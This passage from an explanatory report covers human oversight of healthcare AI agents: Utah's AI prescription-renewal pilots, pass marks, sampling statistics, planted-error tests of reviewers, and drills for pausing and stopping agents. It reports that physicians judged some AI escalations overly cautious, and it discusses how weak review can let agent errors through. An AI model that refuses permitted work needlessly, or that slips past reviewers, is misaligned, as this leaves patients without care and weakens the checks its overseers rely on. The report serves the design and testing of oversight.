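Radiotherapy departments have used layers of checks for decades. Doctors prescribe a radiation dose and outline the tumour, planners work out the beams, physicists review the plan, and therapists position the patient and run the machine. In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012) measured how many recorded errors each kind of check could have caught.

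Staff at two academic clinics reported 4,407 incidents from 2007 to 2010. None had harmed a patient, but 292 could have been severe. Researchers judged which of 15 common checks could have detected the error in each of these 292. A physicist's review of the plan before treatment was the best single check and could have detected 63% of the errors. Every other check was below 50%. Seven checks together could have detected 97%, and adding more brought no improvement. Some commonly used checks did little to improve detection.

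The study shows why a clinic should choose each check for the errors it can catch that the others miss. But the percentages describe what the checks could have caught if staff had carried them out perfectly. They also cover only errors that somebody noticed and reported, so an error that no check could detect might never have entered the data. Ford and colleagues wrote that their results would have to be confirmed with a larger incident database.

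A later study that Ford also worked on, *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (Gopan, Zeng and colleagues, 2016), examined 125 potentially serious errors that had gone through a physicist's review and were detectable there. The physicists caught 47 of them, or 38%. Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate. If a review could catch 63% of errors but catches only 38% of those, it stops about 24% of all errors.

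For *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) planted errors in six mock charts. Eight physicists caught 67% of the errors overall and 92% of the planned doses that differed from the prescription. None of them noticed when the plan used the wrong CT scan, and another physicist with the same habits probably wouldn't have either.

*A quantification of the effectiveness of EPID dosimetry and software‐based plan verification* (Bojechko, Phillps and colleagues, 2015) came closest to repeating the result for combined checks. It covered 343 potentially severe incidents from February 2012 to August 2014. Software checks and radiation measurements together could have detected 91% of the incidents in the most common type of treatment. Measuring the radiation before treatment could have detected 6% of those incidents, while measuring it during the first session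 could have detected 74%. Most of the errors were in how staff positioned the patient, which a check before the patient lay down could not detect.

*Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* (Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 1,599 incidents at a separate department in New York. The physicist's review was the main safeguard against poor treatment plans and caught seven of 22. The therapists' check just before treatment caught many of the errors that physicists had missed. A daily meeting before planning began caught 61 of 83 wrong target doses. Riegel and colleagues conclude that departments need overlapping checks.

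These studies support combining checks that use different evidence at different times. A healthcare agent may make different errors, so a clinic can't rely on the studies' percentages, but it can apply their method to its own incidents. It can mark which checkpoint could have caught each incident, then count how many each checkpoint did catch.

### A decision sequence

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations match human oversight to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. A clinic can do this for every row in its list of actions by taking these steps in order and stopping at the first that applies:

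1. If the law requires a person to decide, that person approves the action before it takes effect.
2. If waiting would do more harm than a reviewer could prevent, keep the action out of the approval queue. A clinician on the spot takes it, or the agent acts and someone reviews it straight away.
3. If an error could seriously injure someone before a later reviewer could correct it, require approval.
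4. If tests show that triggers flag most of the errors, use in-flight pauses and review a sample of the remaining cases.
5. If staff can correct errors in time, and the harm this prevents is worth more than the reviews, review every action afterwards.
6. Otherwise, let the agent act and check a sample, to find out whether errors are more common or more harmful than the clinic thought.

| Action | Deciding step | Placement |
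|---|---|---|
| Refusing treatment as medically unnecessary, in California | 1 | A licensed professional decides |
| Renewing lisinopril, in most US states | 1 | A licensed prescriber approves the draft |
| Adding a newly reported allergy | 2 | The agent adds it at once and a nurse confirms it |
| Deleting an allergy | 3 | Approval |
| Telling a patient that a worrying result is normal | 3 | Approval |
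| Booking a routine appointment | 4 | A pause if the patient mentions urgent symptoms |
| Submitting a claim after treatment | 4 | A pause if the code doesn't match the clinical note |
| Renewing levothyroxine, where the law allows it and the triggers are untested | 5 | Full later review within a few days |
| Sending an appointment reminder | 6 | A sample |

If two steps seem to apply to the same action, or the numbers are close, the clinic can go back to the formulas. Suppose 10% of claims have a wrong code, each error takes 30 minutes to sort out, and a short wait does no harm. With the other inputs from the routine renewal, the clinic would spend an average of 2.9 minutes per claim with approval, 1.8 with a pause, 3.0 with no checkpoint and 3.1 with a review of every claim afterwards. Reviewing every claim afterwards therefore takes more time than having no checkpoint. The pause takes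 the least time until an error is equivalent to about 82 minutes of lost time. Above that, for example when a wrong code could leave the patient with a very large bill, someone should approve the claim before it goes out.

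## Moving the checkpoint as evidence accumulates: Utah's prescription renewal pilots

A clinic can only guess how often a new agent will be wrong. It can start by requiring approval for every action, then move the checkpoint later in the workflow once reviewers have seen enough cases. Utah has written this plan into agreements with companies whose AI renews prescriptions, and it is waiving some of its prescribing rules while the pilots run.

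### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Utah's first agreement is with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is headed "draft", but both sides signed it in October 2025. The renewal service opened in January 2026. The AI can renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including lisinopril, levothyroxine and some blood thinners, but no controlled substances. Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose.

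The patient first proves her identity through an outside verification service, then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for anything newer. If it finds a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. This check could catch the levothyroxine patient's lowered dose, but only if the new prescription had reached the network.

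The AI then asks what the drug is for and how well it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests. If her answers fit its guidelines, it sends the prescription to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system.

A case can reach a physician in three other ways. The AI escalates it if the answers conflict, the case is too complex or the patient may be having a complication. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can refer any renewal to one. All three routes apply throughout the pilot, but the agreement includes no figures for the "predetermined safety thresholds" that trigger the AI's escalations.

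### What the 250 counts

For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

The agreement sets no deadline for the second phase's reviews. State officials have said the reviews take place soon after the AI issues the prescription. For the lisinopril patient who takes a tablet at the pharmacy counter, the review would have to happen within about three hours of the prescription being issued.

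Accounts of the pilot differ on what the 250 refers to. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives the same figure as the agreement, 250 patients. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic requires physicians to review its first 250 decisions in each drug class. The agreement overrides any other understanding between the parties, and only a written amendment can change it. Unless the state has approved one, the binding requirement is 250 patients in total, although Doctronic may choose to follow the stricter rule.

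Counting by drug group is safer than counting by patient, because an AI that handles allergy tablets well may still renew a blood thinner for someone who is bleeding. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine groups, so counting by group would take at least 2,250 approvals before every group had left the first phase. Under the patient count, 250 patients could be enough for all 190 drugs to leave it. If 5% of those patients took a blood thinner, physicians would have seen only about 12 such patients. Even if the AI made no mistakes with those 12, its true error rate for blood thinners could be as high as 22%.

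Counting patients also means that someone who renews three drugs counts only once. Physicians therefore review more decisions than patients, but the three decisions rely on the same history, so a mistake in it is likely to affect all of them.

### Legion Health's pass marks

Doctronic's agreement lists several benchmarks, including how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no passing threshold for any of them. A later agreement with Legion Health does set passing thresholds, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

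| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | About 190, for many conditions | Psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as SSRI antidepressants |
| Approval before sending | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure | More than 98% |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure | More than 99% |
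| After that | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month |

Legion's AI can't renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must hand the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects pregnancy, suicidal thoughts, severe side effects or signs of mania, or if the patient asks for a person. The state calls these "hard stops". A clinic can test them more easily than Doctronic's unspecified thresholds, for example by checking what happens when a test patient mentions being pregnant.

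### How much a sample of 250 can show

To score above 98% on 250 requests, Legion's AI can disagree with physicians on at most four. Four in 250 is 1.6%, but a sample this small is consistent with a true disagreement rate of about 0.4% to 4%. The second pass mark allows nine disagreements in 1,000, which is consistent with a true rate of about 0.4% to 1.7%.

The chance of passing each stage depends on the true rate:

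| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the first stage | Chance of passing the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost none |

An AI with a true disagreement rate of 2% would pass the first stage 44% of the time. If a company that failed could try again with 250 new requests, its chance of passing at least one of the two attempts would be more than two in three. The second stage would almost certainly stop this AI, but by the end of that stage it would have sent about 20 prescriptions before physicians objected to them. A clinic shouldn't wait for the thousandth case before acting, because Legion's AI would already have failed at the tenth disagreement.

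Serious harm is rarer than disagreement, so it takes more cases to measure. If the true rate of harm were r, the chance that none of the first 250 patients would come to harm is (1 − r)^250, which falls to 5% when r is about 1.2%. Even 250 cases without harm therefore can't rule out a rate of 12 in 1,000. When no harm has occurred, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without harm, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

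In the first phase, a physician can also stop a dangerous renewal before it reaches the patient. If no patients are harmed, that is therefore evidence about the AI and physician working together, but the next phase won't require the physician's approval. To assess the AI's safety on its own, the clinic has to count the renewals that would have caused harm if nobody had stopped them.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

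On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that every renewal calls for a fresh clinical decision about dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

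The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. It also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The second phase would start only after the first had demonstrated "consistent safety", and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

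This is a good answer for the first phase, but the board's main argument also applies to the later phases, when a patient may have taken the drug before any physician sees her case. The state's answer there depends on how well the AI must do before the second phase can start. Without pass marks, nobody outside the state and the company can tell what "consistent safety" would require. Legion's figures are public, though they are only a rough test.

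The dispute has since become less confrontational. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the state has set up a joint working group with the board.

### Renewing without the patient's full record

The Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient has received, but it doesn't reliably include blood tests, blood pressure readings or doctors' notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) compares three ways of dealing with these gaps.

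The strictest of the three options would let the AI renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the patient's health record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment. The middle option would require Doctronic to recommend these steps but let the patient decline and record her reason. The third would leave the pilot unchanged.

The officials chose the middle option. They cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. They also noted that telehealth doctors and pharmacists already renew some prescriptions without a full record. Busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual review, so comparing the AI with a doctor who carefully reads every chart would be unfair.

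Two of their other reasons are weaker. The memorandum describes the drug list as excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it also proposes requiring blood tests for four drugs on the list (apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel and chlorthalidone). The officials also relied on a physician's approval of every renewal, but that protection ends with the first phase, just as the missing records start to matter more.

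A physician's approval may not make up for the missing records. A reviewer who sees only what the AI gathered is likely to make the same mistakes as the AI, and these would count as agreement. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes researchers who, writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, made a similar criticism of the escalation rules: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

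The memorandum also proposed different rules for different drugs, with extra checks where a mistake could do the most harm. Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, would come off the list. Before each blood thinner renewal, the AI would ask about bleeding, possible signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. Long-term users of the steroid prednisone would need a visit at day 60 and then every three months. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that the state has removed one drug and improved the requirements for health records.

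### Results up to October 2026

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

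Doctronic usually cites a higher figure, 97% agreement. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and the 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it. The 91% that the first physician approved did not get the same second review, so the process could only raise the figure. If both physicians had needed to agree, the result could not have exceeded 91%.

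Neither figure would meet Legion's 98% pass mark, but that comparison may be too harsh. State officials told the medical board that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful physicians often disagree about the same request, an AI can't agree with both of them 98% of the time. A high pass mark could then reward a company for choosing reviewers who rarely object. A fairer test would have two physicians judge each case independently, then compare the AI's disagreements with them to their disagreements with each other.

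On October 22, the Utah radio station KUER published figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. That is far below the 72% in the May results, but the two percentages are probably shares of different totals, since many people may have dropped out or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list before the AI could make a recommendation.

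In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. That is about 2% if physicians reviewed 600 renewals, and more if they reviewed fewer. Under the first phase's rules, a physician could stop all 13 before they reached a pharmacy. With a 5–10% sample, a reviewer would see only about one of them, probably after the patient had collected the tablets.

Doctronic has reported no adverse events. In the spring, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the reported disagreements as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk" and noted that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

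Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch, and it is unclear from KUER's figures whether it has advanced since. The agreement requires physicians to review every decision in the second phase, although Fierce Healthcare describes that phase as a check of 10% of cases. A 10% sample of 1,000 cases would give the state only 100 reviews to use in deciding whether to begin the third phase.

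Utah expanded the programme before Doctronic's results were complete. On October 5, it announced new pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists three additions: first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. All three could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

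Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, also has three stages of physician review. Its 12 months begin when the service opens, under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Doctronic's 12 months began at signing, more than two months before its service opened. Nolla's wording is better for a pilot that needs time to collect cases, since a company running out of time has a reason to hurry through the reviews.

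### Why agreement isn't safety

Suppose physicians would approve 970 of 1,000 renewal requests and refuse the other 30 because the drug would be dangerous. A program that approves everything agrees with them 97% of the time, but it sends out all 30 dangerous prescriptions. Another program refuses 25 of those 30, along with 25 requests the physicians would approve. It disagrees with the physicians 30 times, so its agreement rate is also 97%, but it sends out only five dangerous prescriptions.

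A clinic should therefore compare its agent's score with what it would get by approving everything. Applied to 1,000 requests, Doctronic's five-month percentages give:

| AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Escalate | 280 | 193 | 87 considered it overly cautious |

The AI and the first physician agreed on 848 of the 1,000, or about 85%. If "overly cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the prescription, a program that approved everything would have agreed with the physician on 655 + 87 = 742, or about 74%. So the AI did distinguish between requests, which the 97% figure alone can't show. Under its agreement, Doctronic must report separately how often the AI and physicians agree on acceptances and on denials, and other clinics should do the same.

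High agreement can also mean that reviewers miss errors. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 1,000 renewals wrong, and reviewers catch a third of the mistakes, as the doctors in Biro's simulation did. They would object to about seven renewals, so the agreement rate would be 99.3%. The agent would probably meet Legion's second pass mark even though 2% of its renewals were wrong. More careful reviewers would lower the same agent's agreement rate, so a clinic that judges agents by agreement alone gives its reviewers and vendors a reason to prefer less careful review.

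The clinic needs to consider what would have happened to the patient in each disagreement. Utah does part of this by rating disagreements for risk. The clinic also needs to look for errors that both sides missed, for example by checking a sample of agreed renewals against the full health record and calling those patients a month later. Doctronic's agreement requires it to report harm it learns of, but a patient who gets ill may never connect the illness with the renewal or tell the company.

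### When to move the checkpoint back

Doctronic's agreement has no rule for returning from a later phase to an earlier one. If the company doesn't meet its obligations, the state can ask for a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. Either side can also end the agreement at any time. These powers are useful in a crisis. For a smaller problem, officials would have to negotiate a change while the AI kept sending prescriptions. A clinic can avoid this by deciding in advance which events will automatically restore the requirement for human approval.

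| What happens | Why the earlier reviews no longer settle the matter | What returns to approval |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor installs a new model version or changes its settings | Physicians reviewed different software | Every renewal |
| The clinic adds a drug class | The dangerous mistakes are different | Renewals in that class |
| The agent starts serving a different patient group | The earlier sample included few such patients | Renewals for that group |
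| A serious error occurs | The agent may have a fault that nobody knew about | Every renewal that could share the cause, or all of them until staff find it |

**New software.** TechTarget reports that the Stanford professor Michelle Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool without facing the original scrutiny. Such changes can be well meant. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it had escalated too cautiously. But the earlier reviews offer the least reassurance about those requests, because a physician had always taken them over. If the clinic can run the old and new versions on the same requests, it can briefly return to human approval of every request after an update, then require approval only for those the old version would have escalated.

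Writing a first prescription for acne is a different action from renewing an old one, because no doctor has yet chosen the drug or seen how the patient responds to it. A good record on renewals therefore shouldn't shorten the first phase for acne. Evidence about identity checks or the pharmacy connection can carry over if that part of the software is the same.

People who choose to pay Doctronic $4 for a renewal may be healthier than average, or they may be people who can't get an appointment. The state acknowledges in its memorandum that nobody knows how this affects the results. If an insurer later sent all its members to the service, the agent might see many more people who are frail or take ten medicines. The clinic should monitor who uses the agent, because new groups of patients can start using it without anyone deciding to include them.

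If the agent renews lisinopril for a patient who reported swollen lips, the clinic should restore physician approval that same day for every drug that could cause a dangerous reaction, without waiting to see whether the average error rate is still acceptable. It should also find out whether the agent failed to ask about the symptom, misunderstood the patient's answer or ignored it. The clinic should do the same when a physician catches the mistake in time, so that it doesn't learn only from patients who are harmed.

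Smaller problems need a numerical rule. Suppose a clinic reviews 50 renewals a month and normally finds disagreements in 1% of them. It could restore approval if it finds three or more in a month. At the normal rate, this would cause a false alarm in only 1.4% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, the clinic would have only a 46% chance of detecting the increase in the first month. Reviewing 100 a month and restoring approval at four disagreements would raise that chance to 74%, with false alarms in 1.8% of months. Because a small sample can miss even a fivefold increase for a while, there is another reason to restore approval after a known change without waiting for the disagreement rate to rise.

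A clinic should need less evidence to restore approval than to remove it, because restoring it unnecessarily takes some staff time and makes some patients wait longer, while removing it too soon may lead patients to take dangerous drugs. But the clinic can restore approval only if it still has reviewers. Reviewing 100 renewals a day takes more than three hours, which staff would have to find at short notice. A clinic that reassigned all its reviewers when sampling began would have to let the queue grow or let the agent continue unchecked. It should therefore keep a named clinician available for this work, or have the agent stop taking new requests until one is free.

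## Testing whether the checkpoint works

The earlier calculations assumed that reviewers catch 70% of the wrong actions they see. A clinic can measure its own catch rate by adding realistic wrong actions to the review queue, making sure that none can take effect, and counting how many the reviewers stop.

### Planting an error safely

Suppose the clinic wants to know whether its reviewers would notice a dangerous lisinopril renewal. A tester creates a fictional patient whose ordinary-looking record includes a note that her lips swelled the last time she took the drug. The tester then adds a draft renewal for her to the queue of real ones, and a reviewer approves, changes or refuses it.

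The software that sends approved prescriptions has to keep a list of the planted test cases, hidden from the reviewers, and never send anything on it, whatever a reviewer clicks. The clinic should first test this block with a renewal that would do no harm if it were sent. Once the reviewer has decided, a message explains that the case was a test, so that nobody tries to phone the patient. If nobody has opened the case by the end of the day, the tester withdraws it and records that it went unopened. The planted cases shouldn't use real patients' records, even though these would be more lifelike, because a reviewer who spotted the error might cancel a patient's genuine prescription.

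A reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted error, so the clinic should also plant some sound renewals that look unusual and count how many the reviewers wrongly refuse.

To test a checkpoint that pauses the agent mid-task, the tester has to plant the error before the pause, for example by phoning the agent as the patient and mentioning the swollen lips. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which proposes ways to measure the review of AI agents' work at AI companies, recommends planting flaws across all the agents' activity and counting those that neither automated monitors nor people find. Suppose the clinic's triggers pause the agent on 36 of 60 planted errors, and reviewers catch 29 of those 36. The reviewers caught 81% of the errors that reached them, but the checkpoint stopped only 48% of all 60.

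### What a score of 42 out of 60 means

Suppose reviewers catch 42 of 60 errors planted in the approval queue, or 70%. With a sample this small, the true catch rate could be from about 57% to 81%. Even 57% is far above the break-even rate for the blood thinner in the earlier example, so the clinic can confidently keep that approval step. If reviewers catch 38 of the next 60, the drop could easily be due to chance. With 240 planted errors and the same 70% result, the range would narrow to about 64–76%.

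The average may also conceal a serious weakness:

| Planted error | Number planted | Number caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Recorded allergy or past reaction | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Missing blood test | 20 | 7 | 35% |

If 60% of the agent's real mistakes are missing blood tests, and the rest are split evenly between the other two kinds, these reviewers would catch only about 56% of the real mistakes. The clinic should weight its results by how often its agent makes each kind of error.

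Hospital staff differ in which errors they catch. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which staff had to find planted errors and avoid hazards while giving an opioid. They handled a median of six of the eight items correctly, but only 55% noticed a documented allergy and only 60% noticed that the patient's wristband didn't match the record. Doctors were more likely to spot the allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates. A clinic that finds similar differences among its staff could send different kinds of cases to different reviewers.

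### Breast scans and airport baggage

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the daily work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. The planted cases had fictitious names and numbers and were blocked from official reporting. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were planted. They learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal result, and none reported recognising one before then.

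The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed earlier. Evans and colleagues think the main reason is that cancer is so rare in normal screening. Even with the planted cases, it appeared in about 1% of scans there, compared with half of the scans in the study session. The two settings also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But a clinic that tests its reviewers in a training session before launch should expect them to miss more in daily work.

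Airports routinely test screeners with software called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener finds it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum score to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report an average detection rate of 88% at one European airport.

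That score may be too high. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the airport's test images, they judged about a third to have a visual flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats inserted among loose items in a tray, but 8% for threats inserted into bags. Screeners who can recognise a fake may do worse at spotting a real weapon. Reviewers in a clinic could likewise learn to recognise planted patients if the patients' records are all short and tidy. The clinic can ask reviewers after each test whether they had guessed that the case was planted, and stop using the cases they recognised.

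### Which errors to plant, and how often

The best errors to plant in a test are modeled on the agent's own mistakes. To find these before launch, the clinic can run the agent on real requests without sending its drafts or showing them to the staff who make decisions. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, call this silent deployment. Clinicians compare the drafts with the full records, and the testers copy the errors the clinicians find. After launch, the testers can add errors that reviewers caught or missed. They should also plant dangerous mistakes that the agent hasn't made yet.

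The planted errors need to be varied, because planting them changes what people look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find rare target letters among similar ones. In one experiment, adding trials with planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68% to about 76%. In another, some students were given plants of only one of the two target letters, and they got no better at finding the other. A clinic that plants only wrong doses may get better at catching wrong doses but no better at noticing missing blood tests. Searching for letters is very different from reviewing prescriptions, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

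A clinic that handles 100 renewals a day and plants one error per 100 cases needs 60 working days to plant 60 errors. Reviewing them takes two hours in total, at two minutes each. If the agent gets 2% of renewals wrong, reviewers see about three errors per 100 cases instead of two, which shouldn't change their expectations much. A clinic with ten renewals a day would need more than two years to plant 60 errors at one per 100 cases. It could combine its results with those of similar clinics, or plant one error in every 20 cases and accept that the tests will make its reviewers more alert. The extra alertness also protects real patients while the planting continues. If the clinic tests for only one month a year, its result may not hold for the other eleven months.

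Reviewers should know that the clinic plants errors all year, why it does so and who sees the results, but not when the next error is coming. The results are better for judging the checkpoint than for judging individual reviewers. If six reviewers share 60 planted errors, each sees about ten, and someone who catches five of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. Punishing misses also gives reviewers a reason to reject anything doubtful and to warn each other about the tests.

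### What a 99% approval rate can mean

Two clinics each review 1,000 renewals and approve 990:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong renewals drafted by the agent | 12 | 100 |
| Wrong renewals refused | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong renewals sent to pharmacies | 2 | 90 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Planted errors caught, out of 60 | 50 | 6 |

Two clinics can have identical approval rates even if one has a good agent and attentive reviewers, and the other has a poor agent and reviewers who miss nine errors in ten. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch shows the difference.

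The planted errors also help estimate how many errors the agent makes. Dividing the number of justified refusals by the catch rate gives 10 ÷ 0.83, or about 12 errors, for Clinic A, and 10 ÷ 0.1, or 100, for Clinic B. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, the agent is making more mistakes than the clinic thinks.

As a cross-check, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI. If a second clinician rechecked 50 approved renewals at each clinic and missed nothing, they would find four or five errors on average at Clinic B and probably none at Clinic A.

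### Measures to watch between tests

A clinic also collects figures on its checkpoint every day. Each can be a useful warning, but none is enough alone:

| Measure | Warning sign | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval rate** | It rises although the agent hasn't changed | Whether errors are rare or reviewers miss them |
| **Time per review** | Many decisions take only a few seconds | A two-minute average can combine 80% of cases at 30 seconds with 20% at eight minutes |
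| **Changes made** | Reviewers change almost nothing, or only the wording | Whether the drafts are good or nobody reads them closely |
| **Waiting time** | Some requests come close to their deadline | A few very long waits, or shorter waits that come from hurried reviews |
| **Needless pauses** | Staff dismiss most pauses | Dangerous cases that set off no trigger, and pauses that staff were wrong to dismiss |
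| **Errors found after approval** | The number rises after a software update | Errors that nobody has looked for |
| **Corrections that came too late** | Any at all | Harm that nobody connected with the agent's action |

When a reviewer changes an agent's work, the reviewer may be the one who is wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which an AI system and hospital staff extracted the same quality data from patients' records. Human error caused nearly half of the disagreements. Someone should therefore decide who was right in a sample of disagreements before the clinic counts them as the agent's errors.

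The clinic can shorten correction time more easily if it records each stage separately, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes for AI companies. Suppose a wrong renewal takes nine hours to correct: 20 minutes until a warning appears, another eight hours until someone opens the case, and another 40 minutes until the pharmacy cancels the renewal. Adding an evening reviewer would save this clinic much more time than speeding up the cancellation message.

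Clinics have few outside figures to compare themselves with. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, released in July 2026, cites a review in which 83% of studies evaluating AI agents used technical measures and only 30% used human-centred ones. It advises organisations to set thresholds from their own baseline rather than treat published results as pass marks.

### Drills for pausing, stopping and reversing

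A clinic can plant errors to test whether reviewers notice a problem, and run drills to test whether staff can then act on it, including at night, when fewer people are available.

In a drill of the pause, a tester might phone the agent at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, posing as a patient whose lips have swollen. The agent should stop, tell her to get urgent help and alert the nurse on duty, who has agreed beforehand not to answer. The testers then check whether the case reaches the on-call doctor before the deadline, and whether the agent keeps the prescription on hold throughout. They repeat the drill on another night, when the doctor doesn't answer either.

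To test reversal, the clinic can arrange with a local pharmacy to send a prescription for a fictitious patient and then cancel it, measuring the time until the pharmacist confirms that nobody can collect the tablets. The clinic should repeat the drill with electronic cancellation switched off, so that staff have to find the right number and cancel by phone.

The clinic also needs to practise stopping the agent completely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, recommends logging each drill and the time it takes to stop the system. If an agent sends 100 prescription renewals in an eight-hour day and only the IT department can stop it, a 40-minute delay lets about eight more through. After each drill, staff should check whether the agent left any case half-finished and whether it repeats completed steps when it restarts. A clinic that has stopped requiring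 approval should also practise restoring it, to find out how long its spare reviewers take to start work.

### Where the reviewer enters in VITAL

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, set out a framework for validating AI agents in drug development and clinical trials. They treat human review as part of the system under test. One test checks whether approval, pause and termination controls still work over a long series of steps. A pause button that works at the agent's third step may fail at its fortieth, for instance after the agent hands part of the task to another agent.

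They also want validators to test the point where the reviewer steps in, because a reviewer can come in too early to control what follows or see too little to spot a skipped step. For the lisinopril renewal, testers could remove the latest kidney test from the agent's retrieved data and see whether the reviewer can tell it is missing. Burugupalli and colleagues consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain the harm.

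The amount of testing depends on a risk score, calculated by multiplying the agent's autonomy, rated from 1 to 10, by factors for reversibility, transparency and effect on patients. An agent that sends renewals within fixed rules might score 7 × 1.25 × 1 × 3, or about 26, which is "very high". A separate rule raises any agent that acts alone in direct patient care to "critical", the top category. The factors are illustrative, and changing them moved some of the framework's own examples, none of which involved treating patients, into another category. There is no evidence yet on how many failures the method finds, though a trial of 12 to 18 months is planned.

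### What a reviewer can fairly answer for

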